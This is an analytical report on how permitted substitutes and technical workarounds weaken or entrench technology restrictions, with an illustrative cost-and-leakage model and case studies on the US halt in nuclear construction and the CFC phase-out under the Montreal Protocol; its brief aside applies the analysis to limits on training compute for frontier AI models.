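# How substitutes and technical workarounds weaken or strengthen restrictions on technology

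## Substitutes, workarounds and the cost of a restriction

Governments, funding bodies and treaties have restricted nuclear reactors, the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans, research on human embryonic stem cells and exports of advanced computer chips. The needs that a technology met remain after it is restricted. People who are barred from building a reactor still need electricity, and a laboratory that loses its funding for one type of cell still has a disease to study. The alternatives they turn to largely determine how much they lose under the rule and how much of the original danger returns.

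A *restriction* here is any rule, funding limit, treaty or lasting halt that holds the development or use of a technology below the level it would otherwise reach. A *substitute* is a permitted alternative that supplies some or all of what users wanted from the restricted technology. It can be a very different technology, as when a gas-fired power station replaces a reactor. A *workaround* is a lawful technical change that delivers the restricted thing, or nearly the same thing, outside the letter of the rule. If a city bans petrol engines of two litres or more, a driver who buys an electric car has found a substitute, and one who buys a car with a turbocharged 1.99-litre petrol engine has found a workaround.

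Two measures describe how an alternative affects a restriction. The *compliance cost* is the value of the restricted technology to its users minus the value of the best permitted alternative. The restriction is meant to prevent some harm, and *harm leakage* is the share of that harm that the alternative brings back.

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models in existence at the time, so the label passes to newer models as they overtake older ones. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers to fit large amounts of data. The unit is the FLOP, a single operation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A legislature can set a limit in FLOP much as the imaginary city set one in litres, and developers would then look for the best model they could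 make below it.

### Three outcomes

A restriction fails most visibly when legislators give in to users' pressure to repeal it and the technology returns. A restriction can also *hollow out*, which means that it stays in force and inspectors still apply it, but it changes very little because users have moved to something that gives them almost the same benefit and does everyone else almost the same harm. In a better case, the restriction stays, prevents most of the harm and takes little away from users. A good substitute tends to *entrench* such a restriction, making it easier to keep or tighten, because few people lose by it.

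A rule that barely restricts anyone looks much like a successful one. Compliance is high and complaints are rare in both cases, so counting violations or lawsuits will not distinguish them. When a rule is repealed, critics may conclude that it never worked, though users may have fought it because it did stop them from doing what they wanted.

### Cost and leakage in numbers

A small model keeps these outcomes apart. It is this report's own illustration, with invented numbers, and not a finding from the literature. Suppose that a technology is worth 100 to its users and does harm of 50 to other people, in the same unit of money. A legislature bans it. The two measures are then:

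compliance cost = value of the restricted technology − value of the best permitted alternative

harm leakage = harm of the alternative ÷ harm of the restricted technology

The ban itself is the same in every row below. Only the alternative changes.

| Best permitted alternative | Value to users | Harm | Compliance cost | Harm leakage | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 5 | 5 | 10% | 45 |
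| B | 95 | 45 | 5 | 90% | 5 |
| C | 40 | 5 | 60 | 10% | 45 |

With A, the ban prevents 45 units of harm, and users lose only 5 units of value. They would not have switched without it, because the old technology is worth more to them and the harm falls on others. With B, users lose just as little, but the ban prevents almost no harm. With C, it prevents as much harm as with A, but users lose more than half of what they had, so they have good reason to press for repeal.

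Subtracting the cost from the harm prevented gives a net gain of 40 with A, zero with B, and a net loss of 15 with C. On these figures, lifting the ban under C would serve the general interest as well as that of the users who want it lifted. But those users would want repeal even if the ban were worth keeping. If the original harm were doubled to 100 and leakage stayed at a tenth, the ban would prevent 90 at a cost of 60, a net gain of 30, and the users would still lose 60.

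Users also choose among alternatives by value, not by harm. If A and B are both on the market and B is worth 96 to users while A is worth 95, they will choose B, and having A available does the public no good. If the legislature then banned B as well, the compliance cost would rise only from 4 to 5, and leakage would fall from 90 per cent to 10. In practice, it matters a good deal whether a legislature can keep banning the substitutes that users switch to.

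A workaround is an extreme version of B. The 1.99-litre engine might be worth 98 and do harm of 49, which would mean a compliance cost of 2 and leakage of 98 per cent. The remedy is different, though, because a workaround exploits the wording of the rule and a better definition may close it, while a harmful substitute is a separate product that needs its own restriction. Leakage can exceed 100 per cent, as it would if coal plants that do more harm to health replaced nuclear ones.

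One weakness of the model is that it adds all users' losses together. A compliance cost of 5 could mean that each of twenty equal users loses a twentieth of its benefit, or that nineteen lose nothing and one loses everything. The politics of the two cases probably differ, because a user who loses everything has a strong reason to organise and a strong case for an exemption.

### Why the cost matters politically

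*A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (Becker, 1983) offers an economic theory of how losses turn into opposition. It describes politics as a contest between groups that want money from the state and groups that have to supply it. Each group decides how much to spend on pressure, and the balance of pressure determines policy. The outcome depends on each group's size, its skill at applying pressure, and the policy's *deadweight cost*, which is the part of one side's loss that nobody gains.

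*Simulating the Effects of Supply and Demand Elasticities on Political-Economic Equilibrium* (Bullock, 2008) works through an example of the deadweight cost of a farm subsidy. A subsidy of $1.00 a unit costs taxpayers $170. Farmers gain $60, consumers gain $90 through lower prices, and the remaining $20 is deadweight cost. If farmers can expand production more easily, giving them the same $60 takes a subsidy of $1.275 a unit, which raises the bill to $242.25 and the deadweight cost to $38.25. When Bullock ran a version of Becker's model of competing interest groups on such figures, the transfer to farmers shrank as the deadweight cost grew.

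Becker concluded that higher deadweight costs encourage political pressure by taxpayers and discourage it by subsidised groups. When these costs rise, taxpayers lose more for every dollar the favoured group receives, so they have more to gain by resisting. The favoured group gets less out of every dollar the state collects, so it gains less from lobbying. A corollary in the paper is that governments are more likely to adopt policies that raise efficiency than policies that lower it.

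Becker wrote about taxes and subsidies, so applying the argument to a ban takes an extra step. Users of the restricted technology take the place of the taxpayers, and the people the ban protects take the place of the subsidised group. Under C, users lose 60 and the protected group gains 45, a net loss of 15 that leaves the ban vulnerable. Under A, the protected group gains nine times what users lose. Under B, users lose 5 and the protected group gains 5, so neither side has much reason to spend anything on the ban. This may be why an ineffective rule can remain law for years without a serious attempt to repeal or fix it.

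Becker remarked that the deadweight cost of a tax or subsidy is lower when supply and demand respond less to price. A buyer with no good alternative keeps buying and pays a tax that somebody else receives, but when a buyer switches to avoid the tax, nobody gains what he loses by switching. Under a ban, the relationship is reversed because nobody can pay to continue. Every user has to switch, and the loss is smaller the better the alternative is.

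The evidence for the theory is mixed, but the part that matters here has held up in at least one test. Ando (2003), in *Do interest groups compete?*, studied the pressure that interest groups exerted over additions to the United States list of endangered species. The groups responded to costs and benefits, but Ando found no support for the further idea that a group adjusts its pressure in response to its opponents' pressure. The argument about substitutes needs only the first result, that people who lose more push harder.

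High compliance costs put a restriction under strain, but opponents who push harder do not always get it repealed. Acemoglu and Robinson (2001) argue in *Inefficient Redistribution* that governments often help favoured groups in wasteful ways because such help makes it more attractive to enter or stay in the group. Where a group's influence depends on its size, this keeps it powerful. A costly restriction could last for the same reason if it shelters an industry that would shrink without it, such as the makers of a substitute.

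### Induced innovation

A restriction can also change the alternatives themselves, because it gives inventors a reason to work on whatever users now lack. Economists use the term *induced innovation* for research and invention prompted by a rule or price that makes an existing technology more expensive. The British economist John Hicks gave the idea its classic form in 1932, in a discussion of wages. He argued that a change in the relative prices of labour and capital spurs inventions that economise on whichever has become more expensive. He used the term "autonomous" for inventions that arise for other reasons.

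Hicks also distinguished two kinds of induced invention. The first is profitable only because prices have changed. The second would have been profitable at the old prices too, but nobody knew of it until the price change prompted a search. Hicks thought the second kind was probably not very common but saw little reason to doubt that it occurred. In the model, an invention of the first kind might raise the value of the best alternative from 40 to 95. The compliance cost then falls from 60 to 5, but the old technology is still slightly better for its users, who would go back to it if the legislature lifted the ban. An invention of the second kind raises the alternative's value above 100, so the compliance cost becomes negative and nobody would go back even after repeal.

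The best-known measurement comes from *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp, 2002), which used United States patents from 1970 to 1994, a period that includes both oil shocks, to estimate how energy prices affected energy-saving invention. Higher prices led to more energy-saving invention. Popp also used citations between patents to measure how useful existing knowledge was to new inventors. This usefulness also had a strong positive effect on invention, and leaving it out distorted the estimates.

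That second result limits what a legislature can expect, because a rule creates demand for a substitute but inventors can meet it only where earlier science has brought one within reach. The energy evidence is suggestive at best, because it concerns price rises rather than bans. Cases such as the phase-out of CFCs would be a closer test. The theory also gives no reason to expect inventors to choose harmless alternatives. A ban rewards whoever restores the lost value most cheaply, and if the cheapest way is to redesign the old product so that it falls outside the legal definition, the ban creates an incentive to do that.

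### When nobody fights a restriction

The cases that look most encouraging are the hardest to interpret. When a restriction has lasted for decades without opposition, it may be because people had a good substitute, or because the restriction didn't stop anything they badly wanted.

Scholars of international law met this problem in the 1990s. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, examined the claim that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement, and that enforcement therefore matters less than many had supposed. They accepted that compliance was generally good but objected to the conclusion, because states often write treaties that require little beyond what they would have done anyway. High compliance with an undemanding treaty does not show how states would treat a demanding one.

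The same doubt applies to the most direct attempt to collect cases of technological restraint, the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* run by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI. The project defines a resisted technological temptation as a situation in which an actor might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back out of concern about downsides that would not directly affect that actor. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three investigated cases: nuclear power, geoengineering, and human challenge trials of vaccines, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. It includes CFCs and genetically modified organisms only among the plausible cases that nobody on the project has yet investigated.

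AI Impacts estimates that forgoing challenge trials during the Covid-19 pandemic meant losing $1 trillion to $10 trillion in value and 100,000 to a million lives. Jeffrey Heninger, who researched the three cases, considers them solid examples of restraint. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* presents them as technologies for which existing institutions have achieved a long-term pause.

His colleague Rick Korzekwa is more cautious. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts' 2023 review of the three cases, he calls the uncertainty over who could have captured the value the "biggest reason for doubt" that they show strong resistance to temptation. An earlier vaccine would have saved many lives, but it is unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more from it, since demand was not changing that quickly. Much of the benefit of more nuclear power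 would also have gone to the public, as better health. Korzekwa cannot say whether the temptation in these cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion.

Geoengineering shows how wide the gap can be between a technology's total benefit and the share one country captures. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and, by mid-century, bring the world benefits of roughly $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year. A single large country could expect at least tens of billions, a small part of the total but still more than the direct cost, so the gap weakens the temptation without removing it. According to the paper, countries held back because there was too little research on the risks, and opposition from climate scientists and environmental groups had kept that research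 from going ahead.

To predict political pressure, a measure of compliance cost should count only the losses of people who know they are losing and can act on it. A drug company that runs an ordinary trial instead of a challenge trial may lose very little, even if the public loses a great deal. A technology that nobody has built has no users, and the people who would have benefited from it may never find out. Delay can also hide losses. Korzekwa points out that limits on deployment slow the learning that makes a technology cheaper, so after some decades the restricted technology looks unattractive partly because of the restriction. A comparison with today's version of the technology will then understate what users gave up.

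A restriction can meet little resistance and still leave the public much worse off. Korzekwa observes that regulators are blamed when they approve something that goes badly, get little credit when it goes well, and are rarely held responsible for rejecting something good. An agency with those incentives can keep such a restriction in place, particularly where social norms make it disreputable to defy the agency.

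He expected the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, and cited Microsoft's recent $10 billion investment in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. If he was right, restrictions on frontier models will face opponents who know what they stand to lose, unless the permitted alternatives are good. He also saw two difficulties. The first is that a data centre training an AI model may be hard to tell from one updating a search engine, whereas a nuclear plant under construction is easy to recognise. The second is that a single very powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, whereas the risk from most earlier technologies grew with the amount in use. If so, a leakage of 10 per cent would no longer be modest, since it could include the one system that does the damage.

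The best protection against misreading a case where a restriction met little resistance is evidence from before it took effect, such as what people were paying for the technology, how fast its use was growing, and what the best alternative could do at the time. If demand was strong and the alternative was poor, the lack of resistance needs explaining, and a new substitute is a reasonable first guess. We can learn almost nothing about the restriction from the lack of resistance if demand had already faded.

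## Coal and gas as the alternative to new nuclear plants in the United States

Coal and gas plants produce the same electricity as a nuclear power station, and American utilities already knew how to build them, so they had close substitutes for new reactors from the start. Congress never banned new reactors, but safety rules and local opposition made them slower and more expensive to build. According to *Nuclear Power in the USA*, a survey by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, no company began building a reactor between 1977 and 2013.

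Few people outside the industry fought this halt, partly because Americans lost only future reactors and saw no drop in nuclear electricity. Reactors approved before 1977 kept coming into service through the 1980s, and operators learned to run them for more of the year. Nuclear output rose from 251 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 1980 to 816 TWh in 2024.

### Coal in the 1970s and 1980s

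In the late 1960s, American utilities ordered reactors expecting electricity demand to keep growing by about 7 per cent a year, which would double it in a decade. After the oil shock of 1973, demand grew at less than half that rate. Utilities had more plants on order than they could use, and over the next two decades they cancelled more than 120 reactors, nearly half of all they had ever ordered.

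High interest rates hurt reactors more than other plants because most of the money is spent before a reactor sells any electricity. A company that borrows $1 billion at 5 per cent and waits ten years for revenue will owe about $1.6 billion. At 12 per cent, not an unusual rate around 1980, it will owe $3.1 billion. A coal plant needed less capital and came into service sooner. Reactors also broke down often in those years, and in the early 1970s the average American nuclear plant produced only half the electricity it could have produced by running all the time.

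Electricity demand still grew. Utilities met part of the growth with reactors they had already started building and most of the rest with coal. Coal-fired generation rose from about 850 TWh in 1973 to about 1,600 TWh in 1990, while gas-fired generation stayed below 400 TWh.

Gas lagged partly because Congress had restricted it too. Shortages in the 1970s had persuaded legislators that gas was too scarce to burn in power stations, and the Powerplant and Industrial Fuel Use Act of 1978 barred utilities, with some exemptions, from building new plants that used gas or oil as their main fuel. Until Congress repealed the ban in 1987, it steered utilities that gave up on reactors away from gas and towards coal, which is dirtier, so it probably raised the harm leakage of the nuclear halt. The size of this effect is hard to estimate, because gas was expensive in the early 1980s and utilities would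 have chosen coal for many plants anyway. The World Nuclear Association cites the attraction of gas plants as one reason nobody started a reactor after 1977, but that explains the 1990s much better than the 1980s.

Environmentalists, the people most likely to object to coal, had largely accepted it. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) reports that many leading environmental thinkers and organisations of the period openly preferred coal to nuclear power, at least as a "bridge fuel". So neither customers, who had electricity, nor the environmental movement had much reason to press for more reactors.

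### Shale gas and the second wave of plans

After the repeal, gas became the main fuel for new power plants. Companies built some 270 gigawatts (GW) of gas-fired capacity between 1992 and 2005, compared with 14 GW of coal and nuclear capacity combined. The new plants eventually strained the gas supply. Gas prices quadrupled, and the cost of gas-fired electricity rose towards 10 cents a kilowatt-hour.

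Interest in reactors returned when gas, the main substitute, suddenly became expensive. Congress offered a tax credit for new nuclear plants in 2005. In September 2007, NRG Energy, a power company that sold into competitive markets, applied to build two reactors in Texas. National Geographic described this as the first full application for a new operating licence since 1979. Utilities filed 12 applications in 2008. Power Magazine's *Is Cheap Gas Killing Nuclear Power?* (2013) reports that the price of gas for power plants reached $12 per million British thermal units (MMBtu, the usual unit for gas) in June of that year. At the peak, companies planned about 31 reactors.

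Then drillers learned to extract gas from shale, and the average gas price fell from nearly $9 in 2008 to $3 in 2017 (Physics Today, *US nuclear industry fights for survival*). NRG abandoned its Texas project in 2011, after spending $331 million on it. In The Economist's *Fracked off* (2013), NRG's chief executive, David Crane, said that electricity from a new gas plant cost about $0.04 per kilowatt-hour, compared with at least $0.10 from a new reactor. Another problem for the project was that NRG's partner, Tokyo Electric, owned the Fukushima plant in Japan, where reactors melted down in March 2011. Crane told Whitford (2011) that month, in *What's next for nuclear power*, that shares in the major coal producers had risen by 10 per cent since the accident.

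The gap in construction costs was wider still. Power Magazine compared two projects in the Southeast. Florida Power & Light finished a 1,250-megawatt gas plant at Cape Canaveral six weeks early for $900 million, or $720 per kilowatt. Georgia Power and its partners were building two reactors at the Vogtle site for more than $15 billion, or about $6,700 per kilowatt, and were already 14 months late.

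Of the roughly 31 planned reactors, companies started building four and finished two. The finished pair, at Vogtle, reached the grid in 2023 and 2024, and their estimated cost had passed $30 billion by 2022. The utilities that owned the other pair, at the V.C. Summer site in South Carolina, stopped work in July 2017 after spending more than $9 billion. EIA's *South Carolina utilities stop construction of new nuclear reactors* (2017), a note from the federal energy statistics agency, lists their reasons as rising costs, falling demand, delays and the bankruptcy of Westinghouse, which had designed the reactors and led the construction.

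Most electricity customers paid more for the attempts to end the halt than for the halt itself. The Cape Canaveral plant added about 16 cents a month to a Florida household's bill, while the same company's nuclear plans, which had not yet produced any electricity, added $1.87. In 2013, the Florida legislature scaled back the law that let utilities charge customers in advance for reactors, so political pressure there worked against nuclear construction. R Street Institute's *Generation Gap* argued more generally on consumers' behalf that government support for reactors would distort the market just as customers "have started to see the benefits of low prices".

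The owners of existing reactors were the ones who lost, because cheap gas lowered the price of the power they sold. Exelon, the largest nuclear operator, lost $800 million in seven years trying to keep two Illinois reactors open. The owners lobbied to keep their old plants running, and some states gave them subsidies. This fits the pressure-group theories, which predict that those who lose most will lobby hardest, but the owners did not lobby to make new plants easier to build.

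### Regulation or economics

Advocates of nuclear power blame regulation for most of this history. They say regulators changed their requirements while plants were under construction, which forced builders to redo finished work and pay interest during the delay. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, agree and add that democracies are especially prone to this problem because citizens can keep protesting after a regulator has approved a plant. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* gives this account some statistical support by linking pro-environmental politics in a state to higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants. If these states were simply expensive places to build, coal plants should have cost more there too.

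Others put more weight on the market. In *Nuclear power in a carbon-constrained world* (2009), John Rowe, who ran Exelon, named public concern and rising costs, which the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made worse, as well as high inflation, poor operating performance and low gas prices. The timing supports the last three causes. The last construction start came two years before the accident, so neither it nor the inspections that followed can have begun the halt. However, rules had already been getting stricter before then, and the causes compound one another. A four-year regulatory delay adds far more to a project's cost when interest rates are at 12 per cent than when they are at 5.

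The direct cost of regulation looks too small to explain the gap with gas. Makarin and colleagues cite an estimate by the American Action Forum, a think tank, that regulation costs the average nuclear plant about $60 million a year. That is about three-quarters of a cent per kilowatt-hour for a 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90 per cent of the time, compared with Crane's gap of at least six cents. The estimate covers only fees, paperwork and liabilities. Regulation probably adds more cost through redesign and delay, but nobody has cleanly separated that cost from the cost of ordinary mismanagement. Mismanagement was extensive at V.C. Summer, where Bechtel, an engineering firm that reviewed the project, reported that the detailed design was unfinished and that builders often could not build what the drawings showed.

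Bechtel also thought some of the trouble was to be expected after such a long break in nuclear construction. If that is right, the halt itself made gas look even better, because the industry lost the skill to build reactors and the next ones cost more as a result. Chinese builders, who never stopped, have recently completed reactors in four to six years for about $2 billion each, according to Makarin and colleagues. Reactors can evidently be built for less than Vogtle cost, though wages and much else differ between China and the United States.

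Crane's figures allow a rough estimate of how expensive gas would have had to be for new nuclear plants to compete under the same rules. An efficient gas plant burns about 7 MMBtu to generate a megawatt-hour. To close a gap of $60 per megawatt-hour, gas would have had to cost about $8.60 more per MMBtu than the $4 or so it cost in 2013, which puts the break-even price between $12 and $13. The World Nuclear Association sets a lower threshold of $8 for companies that sell into competitive markets. If gas had stayed at either price for twenty years, American companies would probably have built several more pairs of reactors like Vogtle's, mostly in states where regulators let utilities pass the cost on to customers.

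Expensive gas would also have produced more coal plants. The early 1980s come close to testing this, since utilities then could not build gas plants and still ordered no reactors. Demand was weak and coal was available. Expensive gas therefore seems to have been necessary for a nuclear revival but not sufficient. Gas prices also affected the value of Exelon's existing reactors, which had already passed every licensing hurdle. The Atomic Insights blog post *Is Rowe right?* reports that Rowe told a meeting of nuclear engineers that the fleet had been worth nearly $50 billion when gas prices were high in the mid-2000s. By the time he spoke, the fleet made up about three-quarters of a company worth $28 billion. The recession accounts for some of that fall, but cheap gas had clearly reduced the reactors' value without any change in how hard they were to license.

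### Where the harm went

The halt was cheap for utilities and their customers, but coal smoke harms people who live downwind, and they had no say in it. *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health* (Severnini, 2014) is the closest study of this effect in the United States. A later version appeared in the journal *Nature Energy* in 2017. The study concerns the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility that produced nearly all its own power from dams, coal plants and two nuclear stations. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, stepped up its inspections, and in 1985 the TVA shut down both nuclear stations, Browns Ferry and Sequoyah, for several years.

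Using monthly output from each plant and allowing for temperature and rainfall, Severnini found that coal replaced the lost electricity at a rate he could not distinguish from one megawatt-hour for each one lost. About a quarter of the extra coal power came from one plant, Paradise in Kentucky. He then compared some 56,000 births in the 18 months before and after the shutdown. In the county around Paradise, the concentration of particles in the air rose from the 40s to the 50s, in micrograms per cubic metre. Average birth weight there fell by about 134 grams relative to counties whose coal plants had hardly changed their output. The average before the shutdown was 3,267 grams.

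The finding about coal is much firmer than the finding about birth weight. Only one county showed a clear health effect. Severnini found none around Cumberland, the plant with the next largest increase, where the air was already cleaner. He also acknowledges that his effects are at least twice as large as those in epidemiological studies. He does not put a value on the danger that the shutdowns removed. NRC inspectors had recorded 652 violations at Browns Ferry in four years, and an outside review concluded that operators could not safely shut down Sequoyah's reactors in an accident. The TVA's customers saw little change in what they paid, with residential rates flat in 1985 and bills up by about 6 per cent the year after.

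In a larger case, Germany closed almost half of its nuclear reactors at once after Fukushima and set a date for closing the rest. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) used hourly records of power plant operations to estimate the effects. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost output. The paper put the social cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70 per cent of it from deaths caused by local air pollution. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes the paper's estimate of 1,100 excess deaths a year. The published version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, 2022), lowered the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion but still concluded that it exceeded any reasonable estimate of the accident risk avoided.

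Germany's nuclear phase-out raised electricity prices for consumers, which increased the profits of most electricity producers, according to World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*. Higher profits give the sellers of a substitute a motive to defend the restriction, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's argument about policies that shelter an industry.

Makarin and colleagues looked for that motive after the 1986 Chernobyl explosion in the Soviet Union. They matched donations from fossil-fuel companies to votes on nuclear bills in the United States Congress between 1979 and 2014. Before Chernobyl, members who received more of this money were no less likely to cast a pro-nuclear vote. Afterwards, the same member became less likely to vote for nuclear power as the donations grew, most clearly on close votes and on bills that directly affected nuclear investment. Fossil-fuel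 firms also raised their donations by about 40 per cent relative to other firms in the 1986 election cycle, although that estimate is imprecise. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions gave many more anti-nuclear speeches after the accident but did not start talking more about hospitals or clean air, so a general concern for public health is unlikely to explain the change.

*The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports that nuclear construction slowed more in democracies with large fossil-fuel reserves. Qian interprets this as a sign of political capture. But large reserves also make fossil fuels cheap, so the same pattern would appear even without lobbying.

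Using satellite measurements from 2001 to 2020, Makarin and colleagues found that the air over the nearest city became clearer after a nuclear plant started up. They converted this improvement into about 816,000 years of life saved per plant. They then multiplied that figure by the number of plants that Chernobyl supposedly prevented, which gave 318 million lost years of life worldwide, including 141 million in the United States. They call the paper preliminary and say that readers should not take these estimates literally.

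There are two further reasons to discount the American figure. First, it is based on the assumption that without Chernobyl the number of reactors would have kept rising at its earlier pace, adding 173 more. But the reactors that came into service during the 1980s had all been approved before 1977, and with no new construction starts to follow them, that pace could not have lasted anyway. Second, the calculation seems to mix units, because the saving is per plant while the worldwide shortfall comes from a count of reactors, and many plants have two or more. The direction of the effect is still believable, because the Tennessee and German studies found effects in the same direction.

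How much harm the substitute brought back depends on the fuel. For coal, the leakage probably exceeded 100 per cent, unless a serious accident was far more likely than the record suggests. Gas produces much less particle pollution than coal, and after 2008 it displaced a great deal of coal as well as the planned reactors, so American air improved during the second part of the halt. It would have improved more if reactors had displaced the coal. Gas plants also emit carbon dioxide, which reactors do not emit when running. Makarin and colleagues cite a study by Lucas Davis and Catherine Hausman of a large American nuclear plant that closed in 2012. Gas plants in the same state replaced its output, and both carbon emissions and the cost of generation rose.

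### A scarcer substitute in 2025 and 2026

If few people opposed the halt in building nuclear plants because coal and gas were good substitutes, opposition should grow when those substitutes run short. This can now be checked, because data centres have pushed up demand for electricity after many years of little growth, and power companies that order large gas turbines wait several years for delivery.

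Large buyers of electricity reacted before the government did. In September 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a closed reactor at Three Mile Island for 20 years, and Google, Amazon and Meta have since signed nuclear contracts of their own. The World Nuclear Association lists three reactors that their owners shut down and now plan to restart:

| Reactor | Closed | Circumstances of closure | Expected restart | Buyer of the power |
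|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades, Michigan | 2022 | Poor economics in a partly deregulated market | 2026 | Wolverine Power Cooperative |
| Three Mile Island 1, Pennsylvania | 2019 | Could not cover its costs | 2027 | Microsoft |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | 2020 | Main customer shortened its contract; storm damage | Early 2029 | Google |

Three Mile Island 1 comes closest to a clean comparison. In 2017, its owner threatened to close the reactor unless policymakers rewarded nuclear plants for their low emissions. They did not, and it closed. Five years after the closure, a customer agreed to buy the reactor's power for two decades, and a $1 billion federal loan followed soon after.

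The rules have also begun to change. In May 2025, President Trump signed executive orders that aim to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050 and to have ten large reactors under construction by 2030. One order accused the NRC of trying to "insulate Americans from the most remote risks" without regard to the cost. Another let the Department of Energy approve test reactors without going through the NRC, and by August 2026 five reactors in that programme had achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The NRC introduced an optional licensing framework for advanced reactors in April 2026 and in July proposed a much broader revision of its rules on licensing, oversight and siting. The halt had few determined opponents for decades, but the White House and several of the world's richest companies are now working to end it.

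The shortage of gas turbines is only one possible reason for the renewed interest in nuclear power. Congress extended tax credits to existing reactors in 2022, before most of the new demand appeared, and technology companies want low-carbon power for reasons unrelated to turbines. Gas itself was not scarce, and its price stayed well below $8 in 2025. Equipment and time were short, which favours existing reactors over new ones that take a decade to build. Much of the contracted power therefore comes from plants that are running or could restart soon. A licence application for four large reactors in Texas is under review, but as of September 2026 no company had begun building a new large reactor.

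Gas also remains an alternative to new nuclear plants. In February 2026, the Department of Energy lent $26.5 billion to Southern Company, whose subsidiary led the Vogtle project. The loan will help pay for 5.3 GW of new gas-fired capacity and upgrades that add about a third of a gigawatt to existing reactors.

In the 2000s, too, expensive gas led to licence applications for new reactors, tax credits and talk of a nuclear revival, but developers dropped most of the plans when gas became cheap again. Investors now have to judge whether gas turbine makers will catch up with demand before new reactors can be ready. Brookfield, one of the owners of Westinghouse, has been in talks to take over and finish the two reactors at V.C. Summer that Westinghouse's customers abandoned in 2017.

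## CFC substitutes and the tightening of the Montreal Protocol

When chemists first warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, companies that made refrigerators or car air conditioners had no ready replacement for them, whereas American utilities that gave up on reactors could build coal or gas plants instead. Governments restricted CFCs anyway. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, they agreed to halve production and use in industrialised countries by 1998, and less than three years later they agreed to end production altogether. Scholars still disagree about whether good substitutes made the treaty possible or the treaty led companies to develop them.

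### From a warning to a phase-out

CFC molecules contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They are stable, do not burn and are not poisonous, so from 1928 companies used them in place of more dangerous refrigerants. Manufacturers later used them to propel sprays, blow foam and clean circuit boards. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs are stable enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where they break down and release chlorine. The chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Ozone in the stratosphere shields people and crops from ultraviolet radiation.

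Spray cans were the easiest use of CFCs to give up. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) describes how SC Johnson and a few other American companies dropped CFCs from their sprays and advertised against rivals that still used them. Almost every American company had switched by the time federal agencies banned non-essential CFC sprays in 1978. Pump sprays and roll-on deodorants did the same job. The alternatives for cosmetic sprays were so much cheaper that Mexican manufacturers switched too, so complying with this first restriction cost almost nothing and sometimes saved money. According to Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, Congress dealt first with uses that had ready substitutes and put off the harder ones.

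CFCs were harder to replace in uses such as refrigeration, air conditioning and insulating foam, but chemists knew roughly where to look for substitutes. A molecule of CFC-12, a common refrigerant, has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one of them with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, a hydrochlorofluorocarbon, and replacing both gives HFC-32, a hydrofluorocarbon. HCFCs do less damage to ozone than CFCs, and HFCs do almost none, though both cause other harms.

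DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, studied candidate substitutes in the late 1970s. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, said in a statement published by the online magazine Grist that DuPont had reported in 1979 that every candidate had serious problems, would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and would need ten years of research.

In 1980, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending controls beyond sprays. DuPont helped organise an industry group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the plan, and the Reagan administration, which took office the next year, was unsympathetic to new rules. The National Academy of Sciences then lowered its forecast of ozone loss from 10 per cent or more to between 2 and 4 per cent. By about 1981, DuPont and its competitors had stopped their research on alternatives. Customers had no reason to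 pay more for a replacement while they could still buy CFCs.

In May 1985, British scientists reported that ozone levels over Antarctica had been falling steeply every spring. Nobody had predicted losses so large or so fast. The following year, two scientists at DuPont ran new projections and found that growing use of CFCs would significantly deplete the ozone layer under almost every scenario they tried. Senior managers agreed with them that the world should cap CFC production at its existing level. In late summer 1986, first the Alliance and then DuPont announced support for international limits.

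The American delegation wanted to eliminate CFCs, while European producers accepted only a ceiling that allowed some growth. The negotiators settled on the 50 per cent cut, and 24 countries and the European Commission signed the treaty. In March 1988, a scientific review called the Ozone Trends Panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments met in London in June 1990 and agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the date for industrialised countries forward to 1996.

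### DuPont's incentives

DuPont fought controls on CFCs for a decade before it began to support them. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that it had a commercial reason to switch, because CFCs had become a poor business. After Americans stopped buying CFCs in spray cans, producers had more factories than they needed, and prices did not rise in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont had to offer its large customers substantial discounts. Dugoua (2023) notes in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, the main statistical study of the episode, that CFCs brought in only 2.2 per cent of the company's revenue in 1986, although DuPont made about half of those sold in the United States.

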